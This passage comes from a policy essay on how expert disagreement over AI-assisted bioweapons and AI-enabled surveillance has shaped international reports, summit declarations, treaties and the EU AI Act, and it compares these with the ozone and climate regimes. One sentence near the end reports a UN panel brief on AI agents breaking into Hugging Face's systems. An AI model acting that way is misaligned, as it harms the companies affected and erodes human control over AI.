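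Those who fear foreign dictatorships usually put more hope in export controls, since the selling country can impose them without the dictator's consent. In 2019 the United States restricted exports to several Chinese surveillance companies over the repression in Xinjiang. Such controls can raise costs, but China makes its own facial recognition systems and sells them abroad. In the trade data that Beraja and colleagues collected, China and the United States together accounted for only 28% of AI deals, so a buyer turned away by both would still have had other sellers. Sellers also can't always tell whether a city will use its cameras to manage traffic or to identify protesters.

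The stakes would justify a treaty for experts who fear permanent dictatorship, but the governments they fear most are the least likely to sign one. Amodei favours keeping advanced chips from China instead. That might slow a future surveillance state, but it would also make China less likely to help with DNA screening and open-weight models. An expert who worries about both dictatorship and bioterrorism has to decide which kind of cooperation matters more.

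Verification would be difficult even if every government signed a treaty. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but they can't show whether a data centre is processing hospital records or a list of dissidents. To find out, inspectors would have to examine an intelligence agency's software and search logs. These contain state secrets and private information about the people searched for, so the inspection could further invade the privacy of the people it is meant to protect.

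Biosecurity measures raise a similar problem. Eight years of DNA order records would help investigators trace an attack, but they would also show a government what each biologist has been working on. IFP supports a shared credential that researchers could use with both DNA suppliers and AI companies, partly because it could reveal suspicious activity across companies. A dictatorship could use the same system to monitor its scientists. Suppliers could reduce this risk by keeping the records themselves and releasing them only under a court order, but this would offer little protection where courts obey the government.

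### What could nearly everyone support?

Even someone who thinks an attack is very unlikely can support disease detection for its use against influenza alone. Gronvall argues for more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness for the same reason. The main objection is that an early warning helps only if governments act on it. Countries can also suffer for giving one. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID in 2021, many governments banned travellers from the region within days. A detection agreement would work better if it promised help to the country that gave the warning.

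Joint testing of AI models appeals to both sides because the results could support either one. CSIS wants the American government to test biological design tools with support from the international network of AI safety institutes. Sceptics would have better evidence if the tests found that the tools add little risk, and governments would learn sooner of any dangerous ability. But detailed results could help an attacker or a rival weapons programme, so governments may share only summaries. Companies might also present a passed test as proof of safety, even though users could later modify the model.

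DNA screening has unusually wide support, but some experts think it gets too much attention. Gronvall stresses that attackers have other ways to obtain or alter dangerous material. CSIS warns that checking orders against lists of known pathogens will miss new designs as AI improves. IFP replies that attackers don't need AI to evade screening as long as some suppliers don't screen orders at all. Another problem is that the American policy gives NIST a great deal of work without guaranteeing the funds to do it.

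A surveillance measure with such broad support is harder to find. Independent audits of how agencies use AI may come closest, since a government that considers its surveillance lawful should be able to show an auditor that it follows the law. Agencies can reasonably object that audits would reveal their methods to more people. Civil liberties groups may object that audits only check whether agencies obey the existing rules, and these groups want to change the rules.

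## How has expert disagreement affected international agreements so far?

Expert disagreement has influenced how international texts describe the risks of AI more than which governments sign them. Scientific reports describe the biological risk as uncertain, and the declarations from AI summits rarely mention biological weapons and never single out surveillance. But governments that refused to sign have mostly cited national security, economic growth or distrust of international bodies. The United States backed the main scientific report in 2025 but was not listed as a supporter in 2026, although the evidence of biological risk had grown stronger in between. The ozone and climate treaties also suggest that scientific agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for states to cooperate.

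### Three versions of the same uncertainty

The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt to give governments a shared account of the risks. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in England, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025. An Associated Press story in Newsday quotes doubts from the report about how well AI-written plans for a biological weapon deal with practical problems. In an October update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warned that AI could soon help people develop such weapons, but added that experts still disputed whether it would substantially help realistic attackers. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

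| Edition | Biological weapons | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | "Unclear" how well AI plans capture the practical challenges | Covered privacy |
| October 2025 update | Evidence "limited and contested" | No section |
| February 2026 | "Substantial uncertainty" about the effect on actual risk | No section, and privacy dropped |

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that "some experts argue" that equipment, materials and complex procedures still hold novices back. They use almost the same phrase for the view that AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Both views can be true, because a task can become somewhat easier and still be too hard for most people. Bengio and colleagues don't tell governments how many experts hold each view or how large those experts think the risk is.

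That is a problem because "substantial uncertainty" can describe two different situations. Ten experts might all think the yearly risk of an epidemic is between 0.01% and 1%, and be unable to narrow it further. Or five might be confident that it is 0.01% and the other five that it is 1%. A government needs more research in the first case, but in the second it should find out why the two groups are so confident, since at least one of them must be wrong.

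The 2026 edition also covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it couldn't include the result of Active Site's laboratory trial. A government that relied on it would read about AI's high scores on written tests but not about the trial's less alarming result.

### Who wrote it and who backed it

The wording is probably cautious partly because people with a range of views were involved. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears engineered viruses, and Arvind Narayanan, who considers AI a normal technology. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, was in the writing group. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors differ on some points, and none had to endorse every sentence.

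Governments took part by nominating experts to an advisory panel. The published list for 2026 has 29 countries, including China, India and the United Kingdom, as well as the European Union (EU), the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The United States and Russia are not on it, and the 2026 edition gives no reason. Newsday described the January 2025 edition as backed by 30 countries, including the United States and China. That edition came out nine days after Donald Trump returned to office, so most of the work on it was done under his predecessor.

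Backing the report commits a government to very little. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't claim to represent any government's views. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the 2026 edition, so it had American expertise despite the American government's absence.

The 2026 edition's scope, rather than expert disagreement, explains its treatment of surveillance. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced AI, and left privacy and human rights to others, such as a new UN panel. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but surveillance should count as an emerging risk, because AI that can read a whole population's messages and pick out the critics is a recent product of the most advanced models, just like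 AI that can troubleshoot a virology experiment.

### A panel that reversed the emphasis

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach, although two of its members are American. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

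The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists the malicious use of biology by people outside governments as an evidence gap. It says studies show that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is "poorly understood". The claim about expertise goes further than the published laboratory trials, which were inconclusive about novices and didn't test deployment.

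The panel is much firmer about surveillance, stating as fact that AI gives governments and businesses the capacity for "population-scale personalized monitoring" and greater control over society. It also warns that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". But the claim about monitoring covers only what AI makes possible. It doesn't address the points on which experts disagree: how often governments do this, how much AI adds to older methods and whether lawful monitoring is misuse.

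The General Assembly also restricted the panel to non-military matters, so the panel doesn't assess autonomous weapons or any biological misuse that concerns the armed forces. An expert who considers state weapons programmes the greatest danger will find no assessment of them in the panel's report because of the mandate governments set, rather than a dispute among scientists. The mandate would probably also prevent the panel from considering a case like the American dispute over military contracts.

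### What a consensus leaves out

Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" at the launch, according to a transcript published by the United Nations. She said that when 40 people have to agree, they move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. If she is right, a consensus report will tend to understate any risk that worries a minority much more than the rest. It can also understate how confident the sceptics are.

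Ressa said she was most surprised that differences between countries were not the hardest part. She said scientists from every region looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. This suggests that expert disagreement doesn't follow national borders, so it can't easily explain disagreement between governments. But she was a co-chair presenting her own panel's work. The members wrote it in about six weeks and affirmed only broad agreement with it.

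The UN panel's agreement with the International AI Safety Report does not independently confirm the findings of either. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, two other panel members were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and the panel's own report cites that edition repeatedly.

Both bodies avoid recommending policies. Bengio said at the launch that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. The panel didn't keep strictly to this rule, since it suggests in its report that coordinated action on shared standards could reduce risks and calls a UN-based forum "one promising option". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that neutral language can itself be political and that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. This objection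 is serious for surveillance, because somebody has to order the system, build it and decide whom to watch.

Readers can also find the same carefully worded sentence either reassuring or alarming. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. People who put the yearly risk at 0.005% and people who put it at 5% could both agree with that.

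The panel's next publication shifted from misuse to loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security because of the risk that humans lose control of AI, rather than the risk that terrorists or dictators use it. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

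### From Bletchley to Manchester

Governments have signed a series of declarations at AI summits. None is legally binding, and they became vaguer about misuse after 2024.

| Text | Biological weapons | Surveillance | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Names biotechnology as an area of special concern | Only general references to privacy and human rights | None of the three main AI powers |
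| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Names AI that could help non-state actors get such weapons | Not singled out | China |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Not singled out | Not singled out | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Not singled out | Not singled out | None of the three main AI powers |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in 2026 | "Bad actors" only | Not mentioned | Not yet open for signature |

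The three main AI powers in the table are the United States, China and the United Kingdom. At Bletchley, all three accepted that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The declaration says part of the problem is that nobody fully understands what the models can do, so it treats scientific uncertainty as a reason to cooperate.

The Seoul statement was the most specific about weapons. It describes AI as posing a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. That wording covers amateurs and terrorist groups but not the governments that signed the statement. China attended the meeting but did not sign.

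The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 was mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and sustainable development. It praised the earlier summits' work on safety but didn't repeat their language about weapons. A year later, the New Delhi declaration again focused on access, skills, economic growth and voluntary measures. By then the wording was general enough for almost anyone to accept, and more than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China.

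India's minister for information technology had explained these priorities in a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report. For India and other developing countries, he wrote, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Countries that buy most of their AI from abroad have good reasons to put access first, whatever their scientists think about the risk of bioterrorism. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%.

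The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, now wants to put safety back at the centre. In September, he was presenting Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: humans should be able to control AI, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should benefit the public.

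Misuse appears only in the last of these, which includes keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors". The phrase could cover a terrorist, a hacker or a secret police force, so G20 members such as China, Russia and Saudi Arabia could each sign while assuming that it doesn't apply to their own governments. More detail may follow, because Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

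Governments that use mass surveillance have not always kept the subject out of international texts. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation that AI should not be used for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China was a member at the time, but the United States was not. The recommendation isn't binding and doesn't define mass surveillance, so a government could adopt it and continue its surveillance.

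### Binding rules have gaps in the same places

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned developing and possessing biological weapons since 1975, and nearly every state belongs to it. But it has no inspectors and no formal way to check whether members comply. After joining, the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Governments spent more than six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits to check compliance with the rules on biological weapons. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't make cheating easier to detect and would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk. The first argument was technical, and some independent experts shared it, while the other two were about interests. The lack of such a system is the greatest weakness in the rules, and it predates any dispute about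 chatbots.

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He didn't explain how it would work. AI could compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images to help investigators decide where to look. But if a government denied the system's findings, other countries would still need to send inspectors into its laboratories, and the convention gives inspectors no right of entry.

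Trump's proposal also shows that a government can support cooperation against biological weapons without taking a side in the debate over AI and bioterrorism. He spoke about risky research and man-made pathogens, and presented AI as part of the solution. The next day, at the UN Security Council, his science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes furthest on both scenarios. It bans companies and governments from collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to look for missing people or victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent attack, or to find people suspected of certain serious crimes. They normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first.

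These limits cover much less than all mass surveillance. Police can search recorded video under looser rules, and the ban on facial databases doesn't stop an agency from using a language model to read citizens' messages. The act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So it wouldn't cover an intelligence agency that analysed everyone's location records to find foreign spies, though other European law might.

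On weapons, the act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its preamble lists lower barriers to developing chemical and biological weapons as one example. The EU adopted this rule the same year that RAND and OpenAI reported no statistically significant benefit from AI in planning an attack, so European lawmakers evidently didn't wait for experts to agree. They could act without agreement partly because the rule requires companies to investigate the risk, which makes sense whether the risk is large or small.

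The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Early signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. The treaty requires governments to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law.

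A government would usually justify a secret programme to monitor its population on national security grounds, so the exemption excludes many of the cases that most worry people who fear lock-in. Governments asked for similar exemptions from data protection law long before AI could analyse data in bulk, so uncertainty about what AI can do doesn't explain this exemption well.

### Did uncertainty keep governments apart?

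Some officials have cited scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay laws on AI. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". In the same speech he argued that this uncertainty called for shared research, and proposed an international panel of experts inspired by the one on climate change. His proposal led to the International AI Safety Report.

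Burnham has drawn the opposite conclusion from similar doubts. He warned in November that AI might soon improve itself in ways that humans can't fully understand or be sure of controlling, and said nations therefore urgently needed to agree. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him saying such AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". One British leader used this uncertainty to justify waiting and another used it to justify acting, so it can't have determined either position.

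Governments that stayed out of agreements have mostly given reasons other than expert disagreement. Neither Britain nor the United States cited it when declining to sign the Paris statement. Britain objected that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with threats to national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance.

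The timing of the change in American policy suggests more strongly than the speeches do that the state of the science did not drive it. The United States signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts in 2023 and 2024, when experiments on biological misuse had found little evidence of risk. That evidence grew stronger during 2025, but American support for cooperation fell after a new president took office and revoked his predecessor's AI safety policies on his first day.

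American policy on AI was mixed in autumn 2026. In September Trump called warnings that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". He later said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). That condition would apply even if all biologists agreed on the risk. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) that he had told foreign leaders the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

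Rivalry between the United States and China seems to limit how demanding an agreement can be more than it prevents agreement altogether. Both countries signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. In November 2024 their presidents also agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though that promise required little of either side.

Commercial interests may matter as much, but their influence is harder to trace. During the negotiations over the Council of Europe treaty, press reports described American pressure to exempt private companies by default. The final text requires governments to address risks from companies but lets each government choose how. Most of the world's leading AI companies are American, so this flexibility was clearly valuable to the United States. But a government that believed in light regulation would have wanted it even without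 an industry to protect.

Public explanations are imperfect evidence, since negotiators rarely publish what they said in private. Expert disagreement may also affect agreements indirectly. A minister who opposes a treaty for economic reasons can cite "substantial uncertainty" instead of the real motive. Closer agreement among experts would remove that excuse, but the minister might find another. Disagreement probably has more influence on governments that are undecided.

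### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the usual example of science leading to cooperation. In the 1970s, chemists warned that industrial gases called CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. By 1986 an international assessment had concluded that continued growth in CFC emissions would eventually cause serious ozone losses. But researchers disagreed about how large the losses would be and how soon they would come.

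British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, which existing models hadn't predicted. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that the negotiators set the hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. They signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Two weeks later, scientists announced measurements from research flights that strongly linked the hole to CFCs.

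Before adopting the Montreal Protocol, governments needed experts to agree that CFCs endangered the ozone layer, but not on the exact size of the danger. Other conditions helped. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, began supporting international limits in 1986 and could hope to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and required regular scientific reviews, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay. The first version required members only to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s, but they agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990, when the evidence was much stronger.

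Climate policy shows that scientific agreement isn't enough. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thought it would take at least another decade to detect the human effect on climate unequivocally. Almost every government joined a climate convention within a few years anyway, though it contained no binding emissions cuts. By the time governments negotiated binding cuts in 1997, the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

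In a 2001 letter opposing limits on carbon dioxide, President George W. Bush cited "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". He also objected that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol exempted China and India and would harm the American economy. By 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called human influence on warming unequivocal, which removed the first objection. The United States still announced its second withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in January 2025.

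In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a group of 134 developing countries, cites the climate and biodiversity panels as precedents for the UN's AI panel. He argues that such bodies can encourage collective action if they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The AI panel has had a difficult start on political legitimacy, because the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, voted against appointing its members.

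DNA synthesis screening resembles the ozone problem because there are fairly few suppliers, checks are cheap, and large buyers have influence abroad. Governments could start with modest rules and tighten them as the evidence improved, which is how they regulated CFCs. Limits on powerful AI models look more like climate policy because they would affect an industry that governments consider essential to their wealth and security, and for which nobody has a substitute.

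Neither precedent fits surveillance, because many governments say that monitoring their own citizens is a public service, and a more accurate measurement of what AI adds won't change their minds. Governments argued for years about how much damage CFCs did and who should pay to stop it, but none of them claimed that depleting the ozone layer benefited the public.
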